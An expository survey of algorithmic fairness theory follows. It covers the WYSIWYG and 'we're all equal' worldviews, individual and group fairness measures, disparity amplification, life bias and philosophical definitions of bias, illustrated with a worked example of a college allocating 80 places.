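An individual fairness mechanism has low distortion between records and decisions. Under WYSIWYG, it guarantees fairness, and the proof is to add up the distortions. Suppose two applicants are 0.05 apart in ability, and the distortion is 0.01 for the test and 0.02 for the mechanism. Their scores are at most 0.06 apart, so their decisions are at most 0.08 apart. The guarantee depends on limiting the test's distortion, because otherwise there is no limit on how far apart the decisions can be.

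A group fairness mechanism keeps the distributions of decisions for any two groups within a small distance ε′ of each other. Demographic parity is the simplest example. Under WAE, such a mechanism guarantees non-discrimination. WAE assumes that the groups are at most ε apart in ability, and the mechanism keeps them at most ε′ apart in decisions, so the distance between them cannot change by more than the larger of ε and ε′. This holds however distorted the test is, because the proof does not depend on the test.

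One weakness of this second guarantee is that group skew is a ratio, which is undefined if the groups do not change shape at all. To avoid dividing by zero, Friedler and colleagues first move every point a random distance of up to δ, and the theorem then limits the skew to max(ε, ε′)/δ. This creates a second weakness, because the strength of the guarantee now depends on δ, which does not represent anything about the college or its applicants. If ε and ε′ are both 0.01, the limit is 0.1 when δ is 0.1, but 10 when δ is 0.001.

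The other weakness, which matters more in practice, is that group skew compares the shapes of distributions, so swapping decisions among the members of one group leaves it unchanged. A college could admit the 40 weakest members of a group instead of the 40 strongest and have the same skew. Dwork and colleagues describe a "self-fulfilling prophecy" of this kind, in which someone deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify discriminating against it later. Friedler and colleagues reply that when an employer invites weak minority candidates to interview and then rejects them, the discrimination shows up in the final hiring figures. This answers the interview case but not the college one, because admission is already the final decision.

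Each mechanism can go wrong when its assumption fails. Suppose the average ability is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1, but the test exaggerates the difference, giving averages of 0.7 and 0.4. Both assumptions are then false. An individual fairness mechanism carries most of the 0.3 gap in scores into the decisions, although only 0.1 of it is real, and so discriminates against group 1. A group fairness mechanism removes the whole gap, including the real 0.1, and so discriminates against group 0. Friedler and colleagues use a case like this against both mechanisms, and conclude that the choice of mechanism has to follow from an explicit choice of worldview.

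### Why yes-or-no decisions cannot be strictly fair

Another of the theorems applies even to a college with perfect tests. If the college can only say yes or no, and says each at least once, no procedure is fair in the strict sense. When applicants are lined up by ability, with almost no space between neighbours, two neighbours somewhere between a yes and a no must get different decisions. Their abilities are nearly identical, but their decisions are a full unit apart.

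The proof assumes there are no large gaps in applicants' abilities. If nobody's ability fell between 0.4 and 0.6, a cut-off at 0.5 would not separate any applicants of similar ability. A college with thousands of applicants is unlikely to have such a gap at its cut-off. The theorem also limits the guarantee under WYSIWYG, which is useful only when decisions can vary by degrees, as predicted grades do. Once the college sets a threshold for those grades, it again separates applicants of similar ability.

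Dwork and colleagues avoid it by using lotteries. Their rule M gives each person x a probability of each outcome, M(x), and requires

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y),

where D is the distance between the two sets of probabilities. Two applicants 0.02 apart in ability could then have a 50 and a 52 per cent chance of a place. In return, the college has to accept that luck will sometimes put the weaker applicant ahead of the stronger one. Most colleges prefer a cut-off, and with it a small injustice to whoever falls just below the line.

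### Eighty places for two groups of 100

Two groups of 100 applicants compete for 80 places at a college, which wants to admit people who can do the course. For simplicity, the entrance test records only a pass or a fail. In group 0, 50 people pass, and in group 1, 30 do.

A college that accepts WYSIWYG takes a pass as a sign of ability and admits everyone who passed, 50 people from group 0 and 30 from group 1. A college that accepts WAE believes that both groups contain the same number of able people, so it admits 40 from each. It therefore refuses 10 people in group 0 who passed and admits 10 in group 1 who failed.

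Supporters of WYSIWYG and WAE will give different but correct descriptions of the numbers. WYSIWYG supporters will say that the second college treated similar people differently, since 10 people with passes lost their places to people without passes. WAE supporters will say that the first college gave one group a 50 per cent chance and the other a 30 per cent chance, although the groups were equally able.

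WAE assumes that each group has the same number of able people, but it doesn't specify that number. Suppose it is 50, and the test missed 20 able people in group 1. The next table shows, for each group, an able applicant's chance of getting a place.

| Places for groups 0 and 1 | If the test is right | If each group has 50 able people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 100% and 60% |
| 40 and 40 | 80% and 100% | 80% and 80% |

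The figures in the bottom right-hand cell are a best case, because they hold only if the college can identify, perhaps from school reports, 10 able people among the 70 in group 1 who failed.

If the college is wrong about the test, either allocation harms able people in one of the groups. Following the scores therefore depends on an assumption as much as correcting them does. *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), a paper on whether fairness corrections amount to legal positive action, similarly lists "data is neutral" among the mistaken assumptions that make every correction look like special treatment.

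Yeom and Tschantz put numbers on both kinds of mistake. In their terms, a decision rule amplifies disparity if the gap between groups in the decisions is larger than the gap in the true quality:

|P(D = 1 | A = 0) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)| > |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|.

The 50–30 allocation has a gap of 0.2. If the test is right, the gap in ability is also 0.2, so the allocation does not amplify disparity. If the groups are equal in ability, the whole 0.2 is amplification. The 40–40 allocation has no gap, so it cannot amplify disparity under any worldview.

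It can still be inaccurate. Yeom and Tschantz prove that if a rule selects both groups at the same rate, its accuracy (the average of its accuracy in the two groups) is at most

1 − ½ |P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)|.

If the test is right, the limit on accuracy is 1 − 0.1, or 90 per cent. The 40–40 allocation reaches this limit, with 10 wrong refusals in group 0 and 10 wrong admissions in group 1. The loss of accuracy grows with the real difference between the groups. If the gap in ability were 0.6, equal rates would limit accuracy to 70 per cent, which is why Yeom and Tschantz consider demographic parity between men and women useless for predicting physical strength.

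Much of this harm falls on the better-performing group. Friedler and colleagues accept that equalising groups that really differ discriminates against the more able group. The guarantee under WAE therefore gives no reason to equalise where there is good evidence of a real difference, unless the college has a moral reason to set that difference aside.

### When the axioms conflict and what evidence can settle

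WAE describes construct space alone, while WYSIWYG describes the link between construct space and observed space. Both axioms can hold at once, although people often present them as opposites. If 40 people in each group had passed the test, a college could accept both and admit all 80.

The two axioms conflict when the records show a gap between groups. If Y′ = Y, and Y′ is independent of group membership, then Y must be independent of it too. So if Y depends on group membership, at least one of the axioms is false. Both are false if, for example, the groups differ somewhat and the test exaggerates the difference. There are intermediate worldviews for such cases.

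Dwork and colleagues had already proved how far selection rates can differ between two groups under a rule that treats similar individuals similarly. When distances between people run from 0 to 1, the largest possible gap equals the earthmover distance between the groups. If the groups are 0.03 apart, their admission rates can differ by at most 3 percentage points. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, add that treating similar individuals similarly will violate equal rates if the groups differ. This claim is too strong, because the theorem gives only the maximum gap. A lottery, which few colleges would want, gives every applicant the same chance and so satisfies both conditions even when the groups differ.

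A more serious difficulty is that no one can check the axioms against construct space. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2021) concludes that because the maps from construct space are unobservable, people have to postulate a belief about them. Evidence can't prove such a belief, but it can make one belief more reasonable than another. For example, the college with 80 places could follow the 10 people from group 1 whom it admitted without a pass on the test. If they did as well in the course as everyone else, that would count against the test.

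The same question applies to course grades as to the sales figures in the hiring case. Kizilcec and Lee list several reasons why grades may understate the success of disadvantaged students, including poorer access to learning resources, prejudice among graders, and stereotype threat (anxiety about confirming a stereotype). Researchers can investigate each of these. They may never observe construct space directly, but a worldview becomes harder to believe if its defenders have to add a new explanation for every result.

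This argument applies only if WAE is read as the claim that the groups are really equal. Someone who thinks the college should treat them as equal can accept that the test is accurate and that the 10 students will struggle, and still favour the 40–40 allocation. Follow-up studies could measure the policy's harms but could not refute that view. Friedler and colleagues are right that both readings lead to the same theorem, but the readings need quite different arguments to justify them, and a college that equalises its admission rates ought to say which one it is relying on.

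The breadth of WAE also weakens one of the paper's supporting claims. Friedler and colleagues review earlier methods and find that nearly all of them assume one of the two axioms. They class methods that equalise rates under WAE. But a college might want equal admission rates because it thinks a mixed student body learns better, without holding any view about ability. Because Friedler and colleagues allow an axiom to be a strategic choice as well as a belief, any method that equalises rates would count as assuming WAE. Their finding is therefore closer to a consequence of the definitions than to evidence about what researchers believe.

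The choice of worldview can depend almost entirely on how one describes the construct. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, discuss systems that predict which students will struggle, so that a university can offer help. They accept that grading is not free of bias but argue for WYSIWYG because a student's final average follows from grades already on the record. This makes sense if the final average is what matters. But they also describe construct space as holding the grade that a student should have received without discrimination, and under that description biased grading makes WYSIWYG false. The purpose of the system seems a better guide. A university that wants to find students at risk of failing needs to predict the average they will actually get, even if prejudice has lowered it, but one choosing whom to admit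 to a master's course has less reason to treat that average as the grade a student should have received.

### Individual and group fairness under the same worldview

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness are not themselves in conflict. Many researchers assume they are and propose ways to trade one off against the other. Friedler and colleagues' argument can give the same impression, because it matches WYSIWYG with individual fairness and WAE with group fairness. Binns gives the example of an employer whose model favours men when choosing whom to interview. The employer adjusts the model, and a man who misses out complains that women with very similar qualifications got interviews. In Binns's view, the man and the employer disagree about whether the qualifications were a fair way to judge candidates, and either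 could express that view through an individual or a group fairness measure.

Suppose a college concludes that hardship lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can then count an applicant from that group who scored 1500 as similar to an applicant from another group who scored 1600. This rule is an individual measure because it treats similar people similarly, but it assumes that the raw scores are misleading. Dwork and colleagues had allowed for such adjustments, noting that some admissions offices already add points to the scores of disadvantaged students.

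Binns sets out the possibilities as follows. Equal calibration means that the model's probability estimates are equally reliable in each group.

| Assumption about the disparity | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| It comes from personal choices | Similarity on raw scores | Equal calibration |
| It comes from unjust structures | Similarity on scores adjusted by group | Demographic parity |

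The same approach works for the 80 places if the test gives marks instead of just passes. If the two groups' marks differed only by a fixed amount, the college could add that amount to every mark in group 1 and admit the top 80, which would give 40 from each group. Anyone in group 0 who lost a place would have to dispute the adjustment to claim that the college had treated similar people differently.

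Binns's argument corrects one of Friedler and colleagues' conclusions, that only group mechanisms achieve non-discrimination where there is structural bias. Their individual mechanism uses raw distances between records, and the conclusion does not hold if those distances are adjusted. Their main claim still holds, because someone has to decide whether to adjust. The individual approach requires a more detailed assumption than the group one, since the college has to specify how many points the hardship took off an applicant's score. Binns concedes that similarity is hard to define in practice, while equal rates are easy to apply.

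Yeom and Tschantz also find a suitable group measure under each assumption. They look for a test that rules out disparity amplification and that a perfectly accurate model would pass. Under WAE, demographic parity meets both conditions. Under WYSIWYG, equal error rates do. Predictive parity does not, because it doesn't limit the gap between groups. Kizilcec and Lee give an example in which a quarter of the men on a course and half of the women would drop out. A system could flag every man and a few women, a quarter of whom would drop out. The flags would be equally reliable for both sexes, but most of the women who needed help would get none.

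Binns associates equal error rates with the assumption of unjust structures, whereas Yeom and Tschantz associate them with WYSIWYG. Yeom and Tschantz have the better case, because calculating error rates means taking the recorded outcome as correct, even when it is a prejudiced loan officer's verdict. In the example of the 80 places, the 50–30 allocation has equal error rates when the college measures them against the test results. But if the test missed 20 able people in group 1, the college refuses 40 per cent of the able people in that group and none in the other under the same allocation.

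Another problem with Binns's table is that it equates the assumption of unjust structures with WAE and the assumption of personal choices with WYSIWYG. An injustice can produce a real difference that a test measures correctly, as in the hiring case if the company trained only its male recruits. The table would then point to equal selection rates, although a company that selects on present performance would be right to accept WYSIWYG.

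## Unequal life chances, faulty measurement and the case for equal selection rates

A bad school can leave a pupil less able to do a university course, and an accurate test will show this. Neither worldview describes this case well. WYSIWYG correctly assumes that the test is accurate but leaves out the school's effect on the pupil. WAE is false on the day of the test, though it may have been true when the pupils started school. Friedler and colleagues use one axiom for both times, whereas *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) treats them separately.

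### Potential space and life bias

Hertweck and colleagues add a fourth space, potential space, before the other three. It represents what people could have become, given their innate endowments. The idea comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who distinguished such endowments from the abilities people realise through education, encouragement and luck. Construct space is then limited to realised abilities at the time of the decision. In the paper's hiring example, a candidate's potential might include a predisposition to become outgoing, the construct is the candidate's current sales ability, and the employer observes only a CV and an interview.

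A gap between groups can now arise at two points before any decision. Measurement bias arises between construct space and observed space, where Friedler and colleagues placed what they called structural bias. Life bias arises between potential space and construct space, for instance through differences in schools or in parents' income and connections. Hertweck and colleagues use the term neutrally, so life bias may be just or unjust. The unjust kind roughly corresponds to historical bias in other classifications.

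"We're all equal" (WAE) also has two versions. One assumes that groups are equal in construct space, meaning equally able today, and the other that they are equal in potential space, meaning they would have been equally able without life bias. A person can hold both views, either one or neither. *Investigating Bias with a Synthetic Data Generator* (Castelnovo, Crupi and colleagues, 2022) treats WAE as a family of assumptions that differ in the moment at which the groups are supposed to have been equal. The earlier that moment, the more of a person's circumstances count as a source of bias, and the fewer differences in treatment seem legitimate.

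### The 80 places with two causes

In the admissions example, 50 of 100 applicants in group 0 and 30 of 100 in group 1 passed the test, and the college has 80 places. Suppose half of this 20-point gap comes from test error and half from real skill lost to worse schooling. Group 1 then contains 30 people who passed, 10 who can do the course but failed the test, and 10 who could have done it after better schooling. In group 0, only the 50 who passed can do the course, and nobody lost skill to worse schooling.

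A college that corrects only the test has 90 able applicants for 80 places. If each of them has the same 8 in 9 chance of admission, about 44 places go to group 0 and 36 to group 1.

| What the college assumes | Places for groups 0 and 1 | Chance of a place for those able now | Places as a share of those with the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| The test is accurate | 50 and 30 | 100% and 75% | 100% and 60% |
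| The test is wrong by 10 points | 44 and 36 | 88% and 90% | 88% and 72% |
| The groups have equal potential | 40 and 40 | 80% and 100% | 80% and 80% |

The table assumes that the college can find the able people whom the test missed. That is optimistic, because only 10 of the 70 people in group 1 who failed are able, so a college that chose among them at random would pick an able person one time in seven.

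If the college can identify the able applicants, all three allocations fill its 80 places with able students and turn away 10 able applicants. They differ only in who those 10 are. In the first row all 10 are from group 1, in the last row all 10 are from group 0, and in the middle row 6 are from group 0 and 4 from group 1. A college that cares only about the quality of its intake has no reason to prefer one row to another.

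The last row equalises the groups, but the extra places go to members of group 1 who can already do the course. The 10 people whom bad schooling held back don't get a place in any row. To help them, the college would have to admit people who cannot yet do the course, and probably teach them for a year first.

### From measurement bias to unjust life bias

Hertweck and colleagues begin by combining the earlier papers' positions into one rule. They read Friedler and colleagues as recommending equal selection rates if and only if measurement is biased or the groups are equal in construct space, and Yeom and Tschantz as requiring equality in construct space. The combined rule keeps the "or", but their conclusion replaces it with "and", so that equal rates require both biased measurement and groups that are equal in construct space.

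The version with "and" is easier to defend. Under the version with "or", an error in the test is enough to justify giving each group 40 places, even at a college that selects purely on present ability. The table shows that this overcorrects, because able people in group 0 then have an 80 per cent chance of a place, while able people in group 1 are certain to get one. When the groups are equally able and differ only in their test results, equal rates correct only the test's error.

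Hertweck and colleagues also object to how the earlier papers justify the rule. Those papers rely on statistical properties and the usefulness of the resulting model, while words such as "fairness" and "non-discrimination" make the justification look moral. Hertweck and colleagues offer two moral reasons instead. The first is merit. If two people contribute equally and a faulty measure makes one look better, that person does not deserve better treatment. The second is responsibility. Applicants do not control a test's errors, so they should not suffer for them.

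They then extend the rule by analogy. A child has no more control over the quality of the local school than an applicant has over a test. They argue that if groups have equal potential, a gap from life bias deserves correction just as one from measurement bias does. The analogy is much stronger for responsibility than for merit. On the usual view, which Hertweck and colleagues cite, people earn merit by what they do, and someone left less skilled by bad schooling may actually contribute less.

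The extended rule, stated that broadly, would correct too much, because some life bias may be acceptable. People make choices for which they are at least partly responsible. Some philosophers also hold that parents who read to their children at bedtime do nobody an injustice, even if the children gain an advantage and the habit is more common in some cultures than in others. The paper gives the example of an oppressed group that frees itself by revolution and, in the struggle, acquires skills that employers later value. The group's members seem entitled to this advantage even though it comes from their life history.

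So Hertweck and colleagues count life bias only when it is unjust. Under their rule, equal selection rates are justified if groups have equal potential and either measurement is biased or unjust life bias has held one group back. They call the combination of equal potential and unjust life bias "We're All Equal But There Is Injustice", or WAEBI. Castelnovo and colleagues call the extended view WAEPS, for equality in potential space, but in Hertweck and colleagues' paper WAEPS is only the equal-potential half of WAEBI. The difference matters because Castelnovo and colleagues infer from equal potential that any difference in realised talent must come from unfair treatment, which may not be true in the case of the bedtime stories.

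### Two counterexamples

Hertweck and colleagues then argue that their extended rule is false in both directions. To keep the cases simple, they assume accurate measurement, which reduces the rule to "equal rates if, and only if, WAEBI holds".

In the medical example, every child would have the same risk of a painful, life-shortening disorder if their mothers breathed the same air. But discrimination has kept mothers in the "green" group poor, and they live near factories whose pollution raises the risk. Doctors can cure the disorder only before birth, and the cure leaves the child with a migraine about once a month. A perfectly accurate model identifies the foetuses that will develop the disorder, so green families receive the treatment more often than "orange" ones.

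WAEBI holds here, since the groups began equal and an injustice separated them. Yet equal treatment rates would mean either withholding the cure from a child who needs it or giving migraines to a child who does not need it. The accurate model gives everyone the treatment that is best for them, so nobody has reason to prefer another allocation. Hertweck and colleagues stress that this argument is stronger than one from total benefit, because it does not depend on making anyone worse off for the sake of others.

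The treatment case shows that the rule does not always hold, but the college's 80 places are different. Everyone who needs the treatment gets it, and people who do not need it are better off without it. The college has to refuse 10 people who want a place and could do the course, and each of them would prefer an allocation that let them in. Hertweck and colleagues answer a related objection by pointing out that a place on too demanding a course can also do harm. That may be a reason to refuse someone who would fail, but it does not help a college choose between two people who would both succeed.

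Their other case concerns drones that search for people to rescue after a flood. Most of the orange group live in a crowded city and most of the green group in thinly populated suburbs. A model that maximises the number of lives saved sends nearly all the drones to the city, so an orange person is, say, ten times as likely to survive. The groups live apart because people had a mild preference for neighbours from their own group, which can separate two populations over time, and not because of any injustice. Hertweck and colleagues also drop the assumption of equal potential. They still think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue, since everyone needs rescuing equally and nobody is to blame for living in a suburb, but they accept that a good policy would compromise between equal chances and the number of lives saved.

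They admit that this case is less secure than the medical one, and a defender of the worldviews has a reasonable reply. If need should decide who is rescued, the two groups are already equal in construct space, and the plain version of WAE supports equal rates without appealing to injustice. The groups differ only if the construct is the chance that a drone will succeed. The example therefore counts against WAEBI as a necessary condition, but most of the disagreement about the example is over which construct to use.

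Hertweck and colleagues conclude that whether to equalise selection rates depends not only on the cause of a gap but also on who gains and who loses from the decisions. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart’s Law?* (2022) follows this suggestion by adding the usefulness of predicted outcomes to their framework, and applies the extended framework to equal error rates as well as demographic parity.

### Deriving a measure from a worldview

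Yeom and Tschantz began by objecting to the amplification of disparity, a narrower complaint than injustice. Of the three allocations, only the 50–30 one amplifies disparity when the test is wrong by 10 points, because it turns a 10-point difference in ability into a 20-point difference in places.

On their account, a measure suits a worldview if it rules out amplification and every perfectly accurate rule passes it. Demographic parity meets the first condition because equal selection rates leave no gap between groups to amplify. It also meets the second under the "we're all equal" (WAE) worldview. WAE assumes that true ability Y′ is independent of group membership, so a rule that always matches Y′ selects both groups at equal rates.

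The link between WYSIWYG and equal error rates needs a little algebra. Let b₀ and b₁ be the shares of each group that have the recorded outcome, and s₀ and s₁ the shares that the rule selects. Under equal error rates, the groups share a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. The people selected in group 0 are a fraction t of those with the outcome and a fraction f of the rest, so

s₀ = t·b₀ + f·(1 − b₀) = f + (t − f)·b₀,

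and the same holds for group 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

s₀ − s₁ = (t − f)(b₀ − b₁).

Both t and f lie between 0 and 1, so t − f cannot exceed 1 in size, and the gap in selection cannot exceed the gap in recorded outcomes. The rule therefore does not amplify disparity under WYSIWYG, where the recorded outcomes are the true ones. A perfectly accurate rule passes because it has t = 1 and f = 0 in both groups.

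Only the last step uses the WYSIWYG worldview. Without it, the selection gap still can't exceed the gap in the records, but the records may exaggerate the real difference between the groups. The 50–30 allocation can therefore have equal error rates when measured against the test results and still amplify disparity.

### Why predictive parity and calibration set no ceiling

Predictive parity reverses the roles of decision and outcome. Yeom and Tschantz use a stricter version than the usual one and require that negative predictions, too, be equally reliable in both groups. Let p be the share of selected people who have the outcome, and q the share of refused people who have it, each the same in both groups. Then b₀ = q + (p − q)·s₀, with the matching equation for group 1, and

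b₀ − b₁ = (p − q)(s₀ − s₁).

Predictive parity requires the gap in selection rates to be at least as large as the gap in outcomes, while equal error rates require it to be no larger.

The gap between the groups' admission rates can approach 100 percentage points. Suppose the pass rate is 50 per cent in group 0 and 30 per cent in group 1, and a college with no fixed number of places admits 99 per cent of group 0 and 1 per cent of group 1. It can choose them so that, in both groups, the pass rate is about 50.2 per cent among those admitted and 29.8 per cent among those refused. This satisfies even the stricter version of predictive parity, although the college is selecting almost entirely by group.

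Calibration is a stricter requirement, since a model's estimates must be correct as probabilities. Of the applicants given a 70 per cent chance of success, 70 per cent must succeed, whichever group they come from. This limits the gap between the groups' average scores, which under WYSIWYG must equal the true gap, but it doesn't limit the gap in selection rates once someone applies a threshold. In an example from Yeom and Tschantz, half of each group would succeed, so there is no true gap. The model gives everyone in group 0 a score of 0.5. In group 1 it identifies a few people who would fail and gives them 0, which lets it give everyone else slightly more than 0.5.

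If "slightly more" is 0.51, about 98 per cent of group 1 get that score, and 51 per cent of them succeed, as calibration requires. A college that admits everyone above 0.505 takes that 98 per cent of group 1 and nobody from group 0, even though the scores are calibrated and the admitted students scored only one hundredth higher than group 0.

A limit on the gap between groups' selection rates misses other faults. Suppose half of each group is able, and a model is always right about group 0 and always wrong about group 1. It selects half of each group, so it does not amplify any disparity between them, but everyone it selects from group 1 is not able. Yeom and Tschantz use this case to show that their criterion is not sufficient for fairness.

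The basic criterion also doesn't require a permitted gap to be related to ability. Suppose the able make up 50 per cent of group 0 and 40 per cent of group 1, and a college ignores ability and holds a lottery that admits 45 per cent of group 0 and 35 per cent of group 1. The criterion permits this 10-point gap in admissions because it equals the gap in ability, even though the match is a coincidence. Yeom and Tschantz propose a stronger criterion, which scales the permitted gap by how much a person's chance of selection depends on the true quality, in this case ability. In the lottery, able applicants have about a 40.6 per cent chance of admission overall and the others about 39.5 per cent, so the permitted gap shrinks from 10 points to about a tenth of a point.

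### A worldview between the two

Yeom and Tschantz doubt that either pure worldview often holds, and they define a range between them. Under their α-hybrid worldview, a fraction α of the recorded gap is real:

|P(Y′ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y′ = 1 | A = 1)| = α · |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|.

The matching test requires the selection gap to be no larger than α times the recorded gap. With α = 0, this is demographic parity. WYSIWYG implies α = 1, but α = 1 does not imply WYSIWYG, because measurements could be wrong for many individuals and still give the right size for the gap.

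In the admissions example, 10 of the 20 points are real differences in present skill, so α is 0.5 and the ceiling is 10 points. The 50–30 allocation fails the test, while 44–36 and 40–40 pass. If the college sets α too high, it may amplify disparity. If it sets α too low, it limits its own accuracy, to at most 95 per cent if it wrongly chooses α = 0. That limit makes no difference here, because a college with 90 able applicants and 80 places cannot exceed 95 per cent anyway.

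The formula compares only the sizes of gaps and ignores their direction. An allocation of 35–45 also satisfies it, although group 1 contains fewer able people. If the test had concealed so much ability that group 1 really had 60 able members and group 0 had 50, α would still be 0.5, and the college could satisfy the formula by giving the abler group fewer places. The range from 0 to 1 also excludes tests that understate a real difference. Anyone who uses α needs to know which group the measurement disadvantages as well as by how much.

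### Who should repair the gap, and whether anyone can measure its parts

The college has a different reason to correct each half of the 20-point gap. Correcting the test is in the college's own interest because the test misses able people. Hertweck and colleagues call this kind of reason prudential, and it no longer applies once the college has found the 10 people the test missed. Going from 44–36 to 40–40 needs a justification based on fairness. The college can object that it did not run the bad schools, and the four people in group 0 who would lose their places did not run them either.

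The objection has some force, because the theories of justice on which Hertweck and colleagues draw apply mainly to governments and the basic institutions of a society. Such a theory can establish that unequal schooling is unjust without establishing that a college, a bank or an employer should make up for it. But if a college does nothing, the applicants who suffered the injustice bear all of its effects, though they are no more responsible for it than the college is. A public university with a duty to widen opportunity probably has a stronger reason to act than a small firm hiring one accountant, but neither paper offers a way to divide the responsibility.

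Yeom and Tschantz accept that it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group, and that some aims, such as adequate representation, cannot be expressed as a quality of individuals. But they decline to supply an algorithm that removes amplification, because they think a model that fails their test should be investigated and that adjusting its numbers to pass would not address the cause. In the example, a better admissions test and better schools would each remove half of the gap, whereas equal admission rates would leave both causes in place for the next year's applicants.

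The halves are also hard to estimate. Test error is the easier one, because the college can follow up people it admitted without a pass. Estimating the effect of schooling requires comparing applicants' skills with those they would have had at different schools. If some pupils had won places at better schools by lottery, their later results would show how much skill those schools add, but it would still be an assumption that the two groups started with equal potential.

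Yeom and Tschantz propose setting α through "social research and public dialogue". Research can help estimate how much of the gap comes from the test, but people have to settle through dialogue which quality the college is selecting for. The value of α is 0.5 if the college selects for present skill, and 0 if it selects for potential and the groups' potential is equal.

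## Philosophical accounts of the standard from which bias departs

Philosophers have approached choices like the college's, between present skill and potential, in two ways. Some look for what all uses of "bias" have in common. Others start from theories of justice and work out which differences between people may justly affect their prospects.

Birhane's (2026) encyclopedia entry *Algorithmic Bias* defines the term as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" linked to attributes such as race or gender. Performance or outcomes can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the others. The invented bank's 30-point gap in lending rates is a disparate outcome whether or not it is unjust, and an accurate prediction may be unjust to act on. An account of what these uses have in common would have to explain why one word covers them all.

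### Departures from a norm

The philosopher Thomas Kelly argues in *Bias* (2022) that a bias in the objectionable sense involves a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. A judge who favours defendants of one race is biased because they systematically depart from the norm of impartiality, while a referee who makes random mistakes is not. The norm must also be genuine. If an employer has a rule of hiring only men, a manager who keeps breaking it is not biased for doing so, because nobody ought to follow that rule.

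Kelly also allows for uses of "bias" that carry no criticism. For example, a biased coin departs systematically from the standard set by a fair coin, which lands heads half the time. Statistical bias is another example, since the estimator that averages 1/8 instead of 1/4 systematically misses the true value.

The account does not specify which norm applies or what it applies to. A review in Public Discourse (2023) points out that an unbiased process can have a biased outcome. For example, a chatbot might produce a random description of a philosopher's work that happens to exaggerate its importance. Similarly, using one pass mark for everyone at the college with 80 places is even-handed, but the result is uneven.

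A critical review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* raises a different objection, that the account covers too much. Someone who makes the same mistake in every long division departs systematically from a norm, yet few people would call that a bias. Kelly replies to this example that the account is an explication, which picks out the theoretically important idea near an ordinary word and may differ from ordinary usage at the margins. The reviewer thinks the difference is too large to be marginal, and adds the example of a basketball referee who penalises the player with the ball even when a defender has stepped into the way. The errors hurt both teams equally, and the reviewer says the referee is systematically incompetent but not biased.

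That seems right if we compare the two teams. But the referee's mistakes always favour whoever is defending, so an attacking player could fairly complain that the calls are biased against attackers.

### Broken symmetries

Kelly notes that typical biases break a symmetry, meaning a requirement to treat cases alike when they are alike in some relevant respect. In *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, Waters and Honenberger (2024) build on this observation by defining a bias as a "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". They prefer this definition to Danks and London's broader one, deviation from a standard, because the broader one would count every crime and every failed tryout for a sports team as a bias.

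One account sorts most biases in AI into three classes. Error biases are mismatches between a model and what it represents. Inequality biases are differences in how a system treats people, data points or theories. Process biases are mismatches between the way a system works and some ideal procedure, such as the rules of probability. Inductive bias is an inequality bias because it favours some conclusions over others. None of these biases is bad in itself. For example, a financial questionnaire that asks everyone about their green cards (permits for foreigners to live in the United States) treats people alike, but it would be better if it skipped the question for American citizens.

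The definition unifies many cases, but it may not exclude as many as Waters and Honenberger want. If a mismatch between a procedure and an ideal counts as a broken symmetry, the faulty long division is again a bias, and a mismatch between someone's conduct and the law seems to count too. The definition relies on the words "contextually relevant" to exclude such cases, so someone has to decide what is relevant.

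Waters and Honenberger accept part of this. They ask anyone who alleges a bias to specify which symmetry the system breaks and whether breaking it is undesirable. At the college, the 50–30 allocation preserves the symmetry between people with the same test result and breaks the symmetry between groups, while the 40–40 allocation does the opposite. Both are therefore biased by this definition, which gives no reason to prefer either.

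### Unbiased models that may be unfair

If a bias can be harmless or useful, removing bias need not make a system fair. Lindloff and Siegert (2025) argue this in *Defining bias in AI-systems* with an imaginary model for designing a school curriculum. Its training data cover every child in the world, including a physically disabled boy in suburban Africa and a selectively mute girl in urban Europe, so no group is over- or under-represented. The model sets one standard for everyone. Lindloff and Siegert expect most people to call this biased against disabled children, but they think the fault is discrimination, because the model ignores differences that matter to learning.

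Some philosophical accounts separate distinctions based on relevant features, such as the shape and colour a program uses to tell cucumbers from apples, from distinctions based on irrelevant ones, such as gender in hiring. On this view, fairness may require a model to treat people differently.

The example shows that perfect sampling is not enough, but it is less effective against a broad definition such as Kelly's. On that definition, a uniform curriculum could be biased because it departs systematically from the norm of meeting children's needs. The paper's subtitle, *Biased models are fair models*, also goes further than its argument, since Lindloff and Siegert recognise bad social biases as well as good ones. Most of the difficulty now lies in defining "relevant", which cannot just mean useful for prediction. In the earlier hiring case, career breaks and sports clubs helped to predict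 managers' ratings partly because they stood in for gender. Deciding whether to allow them requires a view about what may properly count.

### Three theories of equal opportunity

Moral theories can provide the standard from which bias departs. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) argues that "fairness" in this field is a placeholder for several ideas about equality, after considering two other accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. On the first account, the wrong lies in contempt or animosity, which an algorithm cannot feel, although its designers can. On the second, it lies in failing to treat people as individuals, but every prediction generalises, and even an aptitude test generalises from scores to performance at work. That leaves the question of which inequalities are acceptable.

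*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) puts several answers into mathematical form. In it, c stands for a person's circumstances and e for "effort", meaning everything for which society may hold the person accountable. A policy φ, such as a hiring rule, gives people better or worse outcomes u.

Formal equality of opportunity requires employers to open positions to everyone and to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications, regardless of how they acquired them. If prejudice keeps women out of higher education, an employer who ignores gender and demands a degree from everyone still meets this requirement. Heidari and colleagues link this theory to blinding.

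John Rawls's fair equality of opportunity goes further back. People with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, whatever their background. In the notation above,

F^φ(u | c, e) = F^φ(u | c′, e) for all c, c′ and e,

where F^φ is the distribution of outcomes under the policy. Among people with equal e, circumstances make no difference.

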